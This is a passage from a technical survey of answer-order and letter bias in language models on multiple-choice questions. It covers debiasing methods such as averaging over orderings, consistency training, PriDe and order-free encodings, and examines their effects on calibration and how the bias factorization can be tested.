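In tests of three small models on four datasets, the method saved 36% to 55% of the tokens. Running time fell more, by 84% to 95%, probably because the computer processed the orderings together as a batch. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 35 points on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions. In the twelfth, Phi-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. The measured variation between orderings was zero in all 12 because every ordering receives the same average.

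Guda and colleagues used at most 24 orderings. Eight options have 40,320 possible orderings, so a different sample of 24 could give a different average.

### Training a model to agree across orderings

Averaging requires extra runs of the model for every question. Teaching the model to give the same answer in every ordering would instead require extra computation only once, during training.

Guda and colleagues do this without an answer key, by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The training penalises differences between the log-probabilities that a content receives in different orderings. On its own, this penalty has a trivial solution, because a model that gives every option the same probability is perfectly consistent. They therefore add a second penalty for spreading the probability evenly:

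loss = variation across orderings + λ · entropy

Entropy is highest when all options have equal probability. The second penalty, weighted by λ, keeps the model from giving uninformative answers, but it rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Across the models and datasets, training lowered the variance of the probabilities by an average of 59% and the share of answers that changed on reversal by 52%. On datasets not used in training, the share of changed answers fell by 63% to 76% for Phi-2 and Llama 3.2, but by at most 16% for Qwen2.5.

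*PA-GRPO*, the method of Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, does use an answer key. It builds on GRPO, a training method in which a model generates several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. PA-GRPO pools the answers from five orderings, the four cyclic ones and a reversal. The reversal varies the sequence of options, which in the cyclic orderings is always the same apart from its starting point. Apart from small terms for length and format, each answer's reward is the sum of two scores. The first is +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. The second is +1 if the answer matches the content chosen most often across the five orderings and −1 if not.

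With these weights, an answer earns 0 if it is wrong but agrees with the majority, or correct but disagrees with it. Only an answer that is both correct and consistent earns the full 2. The consistency reward alone would favour consistently wrong answers as much as consistently correct ones, so the correctness reward is needed to distinguish them.

The main results compare an untrained model that answers directly to a trained model that reasons in writing first. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B separates the effect of training from the effect of written reasoning. The table shows the model's consistency over all 24 orderings.

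| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 40.0% | 82.5% | 68.9% |
| Untrained, written reasoning | 53.9% | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 54.1% | 89.9% | 77.9% |
| PA-GRPO, written reasoning | 57.2% | 92.9% | 81.9% |

On GPQA, the overall 17-point gain shrinks to about 3 points when both versions reason in writing. Ordinary GRPO, which has no reward for consistency, reached 55.6%, 92.1% and 77.9%. Much of the improvement in consistency therefore comes from learning to answer correctly.

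Consistency also remained much higher than accuracy on the hardest questions. After training, the content Llama chose most often was correct on only 33.2% of GPQA questions, where guessing would give 25%.

The consistency a model learns in training may also not carry over to other kinds of reordering. PA-GRPO's training reorders the answer contents but keeps the letters in their usual order. On PreferenceBench, a test in which the model chooses the better of two answers, Llama was consistent on 87.2% of pairs under that kind of change, but on only 62.8% when just the letters changed and 66.9% when just the positions changed. On GPQA, consistency was higher under the separate changes, so how well it carries over depends on the task.

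### Encoding the options without an order

A third approach changes how the model processes the prompt so that it receives no information about the order of the options. That information normally comes from *positional encodings*, which mark each token's position, and the *attention mask*, which determines which other tokens each token can draw on. Usually a token can draw only on earlier ones, so the last option can draw on the first but not vice versa.

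*Set-LLM* (2025) removes both sources of order in four steps. It first sets all token positions to zero, then replaces the usual causal mask with one that lets prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions. These two steps make the order of the options irrelevant, but they also remove word order, so the model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The last two steps add positions and a mask designed for sets, which restore the word order within each option without ordering the options themselves.

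*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) makes a similar change to existing models without further training. Its proof requires changing both the positions and the mask, although in experiments changing only the mask reduced the variation much more than changing only the positions. On MMLU, the accuracy of the Llama 2 models was within or above the middle half of their results for the 24 ordinary orderings. Removing the order therefore didn't reduce these models' accuracy much, and it took one run instead of 24.

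The guarantee holds only if the options aren't labeled with letters or numbers, because such labels imply an order. Without labels, the evaluator can't use the first-token readout and has to score the option texts or have the model write out its choice. When the researchers put option numbers back on part of MMLU, results improved for every ordering, but the guarantee no longer held.

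## What debiasing does to confidence and calibration

Removing a letter preference can change a model's probabilities even when its answer stays the same. This matters to anyone who acts on those probabilities, for example by having a person check every answer below 0.8. Most studies of debiasing report its effect on accuracy, but few check whether the corrected probabilities match the share of correct answers better than the original ones did.

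### What calibration error measures

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins according to the probability the model gave them, then compares each bin's average probability with its share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their average probability. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average, with bins weighted by size.

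Each calibration bin mixes answers under different letters, so opposite errors can cancel. In this constructed example, a model answers 120 questions on which only A and D are serious candidates, and it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.75. Its letter prior doubles the odds of A against D.

| Model's answer | Questions | Correct | Share correct | Probability before correction | Probability after correction |
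|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Both | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing out the prior halves the odds of the A answers to 1.5 to 1, or 0.60, and doubles those of the D answers to 6 to 1, or 0.86. Before the correction, the model was overconfident by 15 points on A and underconfident by 11 points on D, yet its ECE was zero because all 120 answers fell into one bin. The ECE is still zero after the correction, but the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Computing the calibration error separately for each letter would also have shown these errors.

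*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that calibration error mixes two things that psychologists separate using signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, and *bias*, which here has nothing to do with letters, is how readily the observer gives a confident response. For example, a model that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

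Cacioli's own example is less convincing than the principle. On general-knowledge questions with free-text answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was better calibrated than Mistral-7B-Instruct (ECE of 0.089 against 0.112) but had lower estimated sensitivity (1.39 against 1.97). Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. However, binning the data differently lowered Mistral's estimates to between 1.45 and 1.59, and the AUC, which doesn't depend on the fitted model, was higher for Llama (0.77 against 0.71).

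### Why a fixed prior mainly affects close questions

PriDe mostly changes answers that the model gave with little confidence, because a fixed shift in log-odds moves a probability much further near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. A small shift δ changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For example, halving the odds lowers a probability of 0.55 to 0.38, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.98.

PriDe therefore usually has little effect on a model's average confidence. Zheng and colleagues didn't report calibration error, but they reported average confidence on MMLU, which the table shows alongside accuracy. The confidence figures exclude the 5% of questions used to estimate the prior.

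| Model | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after PriDe | Confidence after PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 49.7% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% | 61.7% |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 59.4% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0% | 75.6% | 57.6% | 75.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 86.0% | 68.0% | 85.7% |

ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The last three models, which were all trained further as chat assistants, therefore had an ECE of roughly 0.18 or more both before and after PriDe. A letter preference explains little of these models' overconfidence. The first two models were slightly underconfident, and PriDe didn't change that.

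Questions whose two highest letter probabilities are close are also the most likely to flip. Ok and colleagues used the gap between those two probabilities to separate flipping from stable questions. The gap worked less well in the least accurate third of their model-and-benchmark pairs (median AUC 0.78) than in the most accurate third (0.91). Entropy, which takes all the letters into account, did no better.

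The gap separates flipping questions less well from questions on which the model always chooses the same wrong content (AUC 0.70) than from questions it always gets right (AUC 0.88). A small gap is therefore partly a sign that the model is likely to be wrong, whether or not its answer depends on the order of the options.

### Calibration before and after correction

Some debiasing methods have less evidence of improving calibration than their names suggest. Wei and colleagues evaluated a method called probability calibration by its effect on accuracy. The method divides each letter's probability by how often the model chose that letter on about 200 other questions. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 8 to 10 points on MathQA, a set of five-option mathematics problems, by 4 to 5 points on WinoGrande, and by at most 1.3 points on four other benchmarks. GPT-3.5 started at about 14% on MathQA, below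 the 20% expected from guessing, so much of that gain only brought it up to about chance.

In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report ECE before and after debiasing. Their open-source tool, AnyJev, gets a probability for each of a fixed set of options from an ordinary language model. It uses the first-token readout, takes the geometric mean over all cyclic orderings, and can divide by a batch-calibration prior. They tested up to 11 models on sorting bank customers' requests into 20 types, sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and deciding yes or no whether a text is an attempt to hijack a model. The table gives averages over the models.

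| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, debiased | ECE, original | ECE, debiased | ECE, debiased with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank requests | 66.5% | 75.2% | 0.251 | 0.223 | 0.088 |
| Newsgroup posts | 60.9% | 67.5% | 0.276 | 0.285 | 0.099 |
| Hijacking attempts | 72.0% | 76.2% | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Debiasing lowered calibration error slightly on two tasks and raised it slightly on the third, even though accuracy on that task rose by 6.6 points. Most of the improvement in calibration came from *temperature scaling*, which divides all the log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 pulls confident probabilities towards the middle. With T = 2, 0.99 becomes 0.91 but 0.55 only becomes 0.53. This effect on probabilities is nearly the opposite of a letter prior's, and it leaves the model's choice unchanged. However, fitting the temperature requires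 labelled data, and Zhang and colleagues used 100 to 500 labelled examples of the same question.

A second test used averaging alone, without the prior, on 213 questions from JevBench, a benchmark of choices among two to six options. Averaging over the cyclic orderings lowered ECE for six of eight models and raised it for two, never by more than 0.016. The mean fell from 0.25 to 0.24, and adding a temperature brought it down to 0.13. The temperature lowered ECE for seven models but raised it from 0.270 to 0.301 for IBM's Granite-3.3-8B. Zhang and colleagues point out that one temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

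A correction can also improve calibration while making answers less accurate, so judging it by calibration error alone can mislead. On a separate collection of 46,320 decisions, adding the batch-calibration prior lowered the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.049 to 0.042 but also lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0%.

These results come from an early report by the tool's own developers, and the figures for the two 20-option tasks have no confidence intervals. Still, the results are what we would expect, because most of these models' calibration error doesn't come from a preference for certain answer letters and so remains when that preference is removed.

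Correcting for letter preferences doesn't remove a model's bias towards certain option contents, and correcting that bias can have a larger effect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that correcting for each option's popularity lowered ECE by 60 to 67% in the setting where calibration was worst. In a setting that tested whether models would abstain, the correction lowered ECE by 28 to 30%, but it was still between 0.39 and 0.52.

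### When averaging lowers confidence

Taking the arithmetic mean over orderings can only keep a model's average confidence the same or lower it. The highest averaged probability is never greater than the average of the highest probabilities:

max_k [ (1/|S|) Σ p(k | I) ] ≤ (1/|S|) Σ max_k p(k | I)

Averaging probabilities over orderings lowers a model's confidence, compared with its average confidence in the separate prompts, unless the same option content has the highest probability, or ties for it, in every ordering. If a model gives "heat" 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, its averaged confidence is 0.8, the same as its average confidence in the two prompts. If "heat" gets 0.9 and then 0.3 in a two-option question, the other option gets 0.7 in the second prompt. The model's average confidence in the two prompts is still 0.8, but the averaged probability of "heat" is only 0.6.

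Whether debiasing improves calibration depends on how confident the model was originally. On MMLU, llama-2-chat-70B had an average confidence of 81% and was right 59% of the time. Averaging over the cyclic orderings raised its accuracy to 62%, and any drop in confidence would have narrowed the gap further. Llama-30B's average confidence was 50%, already below its accuracy of 53%, and averaging raised its accuracy to 57%. If its confidence was similar in the other orderings, averaging would have increased its underconfidence from about 3 points to at least 7.

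Zheng and colleagues report that cyclic averaging cut gpt-3.5-turbo's average confidence from 0.86 to 0.41 and did not raise average confidence for any of the 20 models. The direction of the change follows from the inequality, but the reported numbers probably exaggerate the size of the drop. The figures after averaging may have gone through the softmax twice. Applying the softmax to four probabilities instead of four logits can never give more than 0.475, and it would turn an averaged probability of 0.80, with the rest spread evenly, into 0.41.

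The geometric mean has no such upper limit. If an answer's content receives 0.99 in one order and 0.60 in the other, the arithmetic mean is 0.80, but the rescaled geometric mean is 0.92. AnyJev uses the geometric mean, which may be one reason averaging barely reduced the overconfidence of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. If the factorization holds, 0.92 is the content term and therefore the right result of removing the letter preference, but the model could still be overconfident about the content itself.

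### Disagreement between orderings

An averaged probability of 0.5 can come from two very different patterns. A model may give each of two options 0.5 in both orders, or it may give the first option 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Entropy can separate the two. For any set of orderings, the entropy of the arithmetic mean is the average entropy within the orderings plus a term for the disagreement between them:

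H(average) = average of H(each ordering) + disagreement

H is the entropy in bits. With two options, it is 1 when both have a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 as one approaches certainty. The disagreement term is zero only when each option's content gets the same probability in every ordering.

| Probability of the first option in the two orders | Averaged probability | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within orderings | Disagreement |
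|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

In the first row, a single prompt is enough to show that the model can't choose between the options. In the second row, either prompt alone suggests a fairly confident answer, and only comparing the two orders reveals that the model is following the letter. The factorization gives both rows a content term of 0.5, but the favored letter's prior is 0.5 in the first row and 0.9 in the second. The averaged probability is the same in both rows, so it can't show that a single-prompt result is safe to use in the first but misleading in the second.

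Disagreement between orders doesn't always mean that the model is undecided about the content. The option that received 0.99 and 0.60, for example, leads in both orders. The amount of disagreement is therefore most informative alongside the averaged probability.

Zhang and colleagues use the connection between close questions and order effects to reduce the number of orderings they run. Their tool runs one ordering at a time and stops once the leading option is far enough ahead of the second in log-odds. They use log-odds because the gap between the probabilities stops growing once the leader's probability is close to 1. They chose the stopping threshold on one set of unlabelled inputs and checked it on another. For Qwen2.5-7B, the tool needed an average of 10.6 of 18 orderings on one task and 9.0 of 20 on another. On both tasks, they could state with 95% confidence that stopping early changed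 fewer than 1% of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, the method didn't meet that target on either task.

An answer that has settled across orderings can still be wrong. On the 18-option task, Qwen2.5-7B was right only about 70% of the time, whether the procedure stopped early or used every ordering. Disagreement between orderings can reveal errors caused by an option's position, but not errors caused by its content, such as a preference for a famous name.

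## Testing whether the factorization holds

PriDe's formula returns a letter prior for any input probabilities, so a test of the factorization must check for results that the factorization rules out. The number of such results that a single question can provide depends on how many options it has.

### What one question can contradict

Each ordering of n options gives n − 1 independent log-odds, such as those of A against every other letter. The n cyclic orderings together give n(n − 1). The factorization has to reproduce them with n − 1 numbers for the letter prior and n − 1 for the content term, which leaves

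n(n − 1) − 2(n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2)

conditions that the probabilities must meet if it holds.

| Options | Observed log-odds | Unknowns | Conditions left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 72 |

Statisticians get the same count for a *Latin square*, an experimental layout in which every treatment appears once in each row and each column. Here the letters are the treatments, the contents are the rows and the orderings are the columns. The leftover conditions show whether the effects of all three on the log-probabilities are additive.

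Testing more orderings adds conditions that the factorization must meet without adding unknowns. All 24 orderings of four options give 72 log-odds, which leaves 66 conditions after the six unknowns are estimated. An evaluator could estimate the prior and the content term from the four cyclic orderings, then check how well they predict the other 20. This is a more demanding test because the cyclic orderings keep most neighbouring options together.

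With two options, the factorization cannot be tested, because some prior and content term will exactly reproduce any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A labels option x and 0.6 when A labels option y. A prior of 0.71 for A and a content term of 0.62 for x fit both probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, a prior of 0.66 and a content term of 0.82 would fit them.

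Two-option questions can test the factorization only if they are assumed to share one prior. Under that assumption, prior estimates of 0.71 and 0.66 from two questions can't both be right. Q such questions give 2Q log-odds and Q + 1 unknowns, leaving Q − 1 conditions that test whether the letter preference is the same on every question.

This makes it easier to interpret PriDe's mixed results for models that judge which of two answers is better. If every comparison had shared one prior, dividing by it would have made the judgments consistent. But in the test by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B became much less consistent on JudgeBench. Unless the estimated prior was badly off, the letter preference must have varied widely between comparisons. Comparing the two answer orders can't show why it varied. The model may favour a letter more strongly on some comparisons, or the two answers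 may affect each other differently depending on which comes first.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) uses a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability together with one preference for each displayed position, assuming that this preference stays the same on every question. Testing this assumption would require comparing the statistical model with a version in which the preference can vary between questions.

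### A model that compares neighbouring options

The factorization can fail even when a model has no preference for any letter or position. Suppose a model gives three options, x, y and z, weights of 3, 2 and 1, but y's weight doubles to 4 whenever y comes directly after x, because y looks better beside x.

| Contents under A, B, C | Probability of A, B, C | Choice | Content term for x, y, z after dividing by the prior | Choice |
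|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.375, 0.500, 0.125 | y | 0.43, 0.46, 0.11 | y |
| z, x, y | 0.125, 0.375, 0.500 | y | 0.36, 0.48, 0.15 | y |
| y, z, x | 0.333, 0.167, 0.500 | x | 0.46, 0.39, 0.15 | x |

PriDe's formula gives a prior of 0.28 for A and 0.36 each for B and C. The apparent preference against A comes entirely from the comparison between x and y, because in these orderings y doesn't get its bonus only when it is listed first. Dividing by the prior leaves three different content terms, and the answer still changes in the last row.

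With three options, the two conditions amount to the equality of three products. Each product takes one probability from each row, so that every letter and every content occurs once:

- A from the first row, C from the second and B from the third give 0.375 × 0.500 × 0.167, or 0.031.
- B, A and C give 0.500 × 0.125 × 0.500, or 0.031.
- C, B and A give 0.125 × 0.375 × 0.333, or 0.016.

The last product is half the size of the others, so no combination of letter prior and content term can reproduce the table. The misfit understates the interaction that causes it, because the fit attributes part of the doubling to the letters and part to the contents.

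No real model will meet the conditions exactly, so the important quantity is how far it departs from them. This is easy to check for an open-weight model, because the same prompt gives essentially the same probabilities every time. Published tests mostly use coarser measures.

### Whether the answers agree after the correction

If the factorization holds, removing the right prior should leave the same content term, and so the same answer, in every ordering. An evaluator can test this by counting how many questions still flip after the correction. An absence of flips is only weak evidence for the factorization. If y's weights were 20 and 40 instead of 2 and 4, the constructed model would violate the factorization just as much but choose y every time. Remaining flips are more informative, provided that repeating a prompt doesn't change the answer. Ok and colleagues state that assumption for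 their open-weight models and leave the closed ones out of this analysis.

Dividing PriDe's prior out of every ordering reduced the positional skew by about a third on benchmarks with at least three options (an average change of −0.38 in its logarithm), but the flip rate stayed about the same. The correction stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and made another 2.7% start.

Before the correction, 34.9% of the answers to flipping questions were on the letter that the prior favoured most. After it, 22.8% of the answers to the same questions were on that letter, which is close to an even share. The answers still moved between contents but no longer gathered on one letter.

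The choice of orderings doesn't explain this. Ok and colleagues repeated the comparison with eleven other balanced sets of four orderings, using models they had run in all 24. PriDe changed the flip rate, which started at about 45%, by between −0.3 and +0.4 percentage points. It also didn't make answers more stable across sets. Of the questions whose answers didn't flip in the cyclic orderings, 14.6% flipped in another balanced set before the correction and 15.8% after it.

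These results show that no single letter prior fits every question. The factorization could still hold within each question, as it does in this constructed example with two options. The model favours A by 1.3 in log-odds on half of 200 questions and favours B by 0.7 on the other half. A question flips if the log-odds gap between its two contents is smaller than the letter preference, and these gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 5. The correction subtracts the average preference, 0.3 towards A, on every question.

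| Letter preference | Questions | Flips before correction | Flips after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 towards A | 100 | 26, always answering A | 20, always answering A |
| 0.7 towards B | 100 | 14, always answering B | 20, always answering B |
| All questions | 200 | 40, with 65% of answers on A | 40, with 50% of answers on A |

The correction removes the skew, but six questions stop flipping and six others start. Ok and colleagues found much the same, yet in this example the factorization holds exactly on every question. The correction doesn't reduce the number of flips because the preference varies between questions by more than its average.

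Pezeshkpour and Hruschka expected such variation, since in their conjecture the position that a model favours depends on the question.

Ok and colleagues avoid choosing between three possible causes of the remaining flips: error in the estimated prior, a preference specific to each question, and any other departure from PriDe's model, such as the comparison between neighbours. Estimation error could matter on the smaller benchmarks. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had 219 usable questions, so each model's prior came from a 5% sample of about 11. Giving each question its own prior would remove the first two causes, and any remaining disagreement between orderings of the same question would be evidence against the factorization itself.

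### Controls with a shuffled prior and an added preference

Ok and colleagues tested whether PriDe's prior is mostly noise, as the unchanged flip rate might suggest, by reassigning its values to the wrong letters, for example by giving A's value to C. A shuffled prior is exactly as uneven as the original and changes the probabilities by similar amounts, so any difference in results must come from matching values to the right letters. For four-option questions, they averaged over all 23 incorrect assignments. They also tried both priors at half strength by taking the square root of each value before dividing. The table gives average changes across benchmarks, including those with two options.

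| Prior divided out | Positional skew | Flip rate | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, full strength | −36% | −2.1% | +0.5 |
| Shuffled, full strength | +34% | +7.4% | −0.6 |
| Estimated, half strength | −27% | −2.5% | +0.4 |
| Shuffled, half strength | +14% | +2.7% | −0.2 |

The estimated prior lowers the skew and the shuffled one raises it by about as much, so PriDe measures a real preference that many questions share. On four-option benchmarks, the letters that flipping answers gathered on also closely matched the letters the prior favoured, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87 (1 means the same direction), compared with −0.10 for the shuffled priors.

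Ok and colleagues added known preferences to the models' logits. Each addition was the same on every question, so the experiment shows how well PriDe works when its assumption is true. The additions had a root-mean-square size of one logit. A preference of that size for A and B over C and D multiplies the odds of A against D by about 7.4, and PriDe still removed most of it.

The added amounts multiply each question's own prior by the same factors, apart from rescaling. They would cancel exactly if PriDe averaged the logarithms of those priors. PriDe averages the rescaled priors themselves, so the amounts cancel only approximately, leaving a small remainder.

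PriDe can therefore remove a strong preference when it is identical on every question. The experiment does not measure estimation error in the original prior, because even a single question would be enough to detect a constant added preference.

### Whether a correction transfers

If a model's letter preference hardly depends on the question, a prior estimated on one set of questions should also work on another. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five groups of four-option questions: MMLU's four broad subject areas and ARC-Challenge. They estimated each of 20 models' priors on 5% of one group and applied them to another. The transferred priors still reduced the recall spread reasonably well. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the groups were very different, for instance when a prior from the humanities or from science and engineering was applied to ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues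 recommend re-estimating the prior when the type of question changes.

Earlier observations support the same conclusion. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that each of several models was consistent in the answer positions it favoured across datasets in different languages. One dataset consisted of newly generated mathematics questions that the models couldn't have seen in training, so the preferences don't seem to depend on memorising the questions.

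Bhatt and Ivanova reached nearly the opposite conclusion with RBCorr, their correction based on average log-probabilities. They tested whether a correction estimated in one setting worked in another that differed only in dataset, model or prompt format. They transferred corrections only between datasets with the same answer labels and between models from the same family. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain achieved by a correction estimated on the target itself.

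| What changed | Transfers tried | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all transfers (points) | Average change in bias, all transfers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 | +3.0 |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 | +1.4 |

The success rates understate how well corrections for answer-letter bias transfer. RBCorr barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU even when the bias was estimated on the dataset being tested. On the science and engineering subjects, 80% of its 0.2-point gain is only about four extra correct answers out of 2,400, so a correction estimated on another dataset could remove all the bias and still miss that threshold by chance. On the humanities, accuracy fell, so there was no gain to keep.

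The two studies also cover different material. Judging by the number of possible combinations, 432 of the 912 dataset transfers were between groups of MMLU subjects. The rest used yes/no questions or the labels 0, 1 and 2. In those cases, the words and the task may influence the preference more than they do with arbitrary letters.

The averages over all transfers, which don't depend on the 80% rule, show that a correction from another dataset still helps a little, while one from another model or prompt format makes the bias worse. The result for models is unsurprising, since even related models favour different letters. The result for prompts matters more for understanding what the prior measures, because the same model, answering the same questions, needs a different correction when the instructions or worked examples change.

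Bhatt and Ivanova also found that a correction could transfer better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction. This doesn't count against the factorization, because when two datasets have slightly different priors, the same error can change more answers in the one with more nearly tied options.

Transfer tests how constant the prior is, not whether the factorization holds. The factorization could hold on every question while the priors vary too much to transfer. It could also fail on every question while the model's average letter preference is the same on two datasets, in which case a correction estimated on one would still even out the model's use of letters on the other.

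### Changing the bias without changing the evidence

The factorization also predicts what should happen when someone deliberately changes a model's bias. The estimated prior should move and the content term should stay where it was. Psychologists call this *selective influence* and use it to test signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the observer requires before giving a particular answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

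d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are calculated from the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (FA), using z to convert each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a judge calls 84% of AI-written texts "AI" and does the same for 16% of human texts. Then d′ is about 2 and c is 0. If the judge learns that most of the texts come from an AI, the rates might rise to 93% and 31%. The criterion then falls to about −0.5, but d′ stays at about 2.

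In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran this test on six open-weight language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after *post-training*, which turns a model trained only to predict text into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock computed the log-odds of the answer words "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) from the next-token probabilities, and changed the bias by stating in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

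Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it couldn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The average change in the criterion was 1.19 across all 72. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and sensitivity changed reliably in three.

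Selective influence therefore held approximately. A change of 0.14 is small compared with 1.19, but many of the models had sensitivities close to zero on this task, and the post-training effect that Laubrock wanted to measure was only about 0.34.

The log-odds provide a closer test of the factorization, which predicts that a change in bias shifts them by the same amount for every text. For an ideal observer who trusts the stated shares, that amount would be ln 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, the models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but fairly evenly, with a standard deviation between texts of 0.08 to 0.33. After post-training, the average shift was 3.67 to 10.93 for five of the six models, and the standard deviation reached 3.14. A constant shift describes the earlier versions much better than most of the later ones, partly because post-training also made the log-odds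 more extreme in general.

Even the fairly uniform shifts could change the ranking of texts. Before post-training, the log-odds of texts from the same class had a standard deviation of only 0.21 to 0.53, so an uneven shift of 0.33 is not negligible.

A stated base rate also differs from a letter preference because it gives the model relevant information, which an option's letter does not. The study's closest parallel to a letter preference is the order in which the prompt named the two answers. Changing that order moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and sensitivity by 0.16, so the effect was mostly a bias, again with some change in sensitivity. OLMo 2, for example, answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with one order and 0% with the other.

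### Similar tests with letters and positions

With answer letters, the natural manipulation is to change the symbols and leave the options alone. Zheng and colleagues did this with gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Measure | Capital letters | Small letters | Numbers | Capitals in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU recall spread | 5.5 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| ARC-Challenge recall spread | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
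| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 84.3 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

On MMLU, the spread more than doubled between numbers and bracketed letters, while accuracy stayed within 1.4 points across all four symbol sets. This roughly matches the prediction of selective influence, but accuracy is a poor measure of the content term. A model can keep the same score while changing many answers, and accuracy also depends on the letter preference. A proper test would estimate each question's content term separately for each symbol set and compare the estimates.

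Changing the temperature wouldn't work as a way to manipulate the letter prior. Cacioli treats temperature as a way to move the criterion in free-text answers, but in the factorization it divides the letter and content parts of the log-odds by the same number. For the four-option task, Cacioli also calculates sensitivity from the share of correct answers, using a formula that assumes no preference among the options' positions. A model with a strong letter preference would get fewer answers right and so appear less sensitive.

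Another approach is to remove the information in the options so that only the preference remains. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* came close to this by showing models legal options without their questions. If a model's choice depends only on position, its accuracy when the correct option is in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 1 whatever its preference. For one model they added up to 1.427, and its accuracy exceeded the picking rate in every position, so something in the correct options influenced its choice even without the question. For Amazon's Nova Pro the sum was 1.085, which was not distinguishable from chance in the study. The test can detect the influence of content without assuming the factorization, but it doesn't show whether the effects of content and position multiply.

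*Maya a1* (2026) removes the content more completely by giving every option the same description. The model it studies is built to choose among listed options rather than to write text. Option names are assigned to positions at random, which separates a preference for a position from a preference for a name. In a version without option shuffling, the most probable position was 1.2 to 1.5 times as probable as the least probable one, depending on the number of options. The model also preferred some names to others.

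Training on shuffled options removed most of the content-dependent flips in realistic questions, but the preference among identical options remained. This supports treating the two as separate parts of the order effect, but doesn't establish that they multiply. A position preference this weak would change few answers when one option is clearly ahead, so the result also fits a fixed prior combined with a content term that training had made more decisive.

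## How models bind option content to letters internally

The factorization assumes that a model's letter preference is separate from its evaluation of the content. The model might, for example, first pick the best option and then attach a letter to it, so that a preference for A could enter at the second step without affecting the first. Output probabilities can't show whether models work this way, so several groups of researchers have examined their internal calculations.

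These models process a prompt in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer updates, and the last token's final vector determines the next-token probabilities. An *attention head* carries information from earlier tokens to a later one, while a *feed-forward layer* works on each token separately. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check how the answer changes.

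### Heads that find the correct letter

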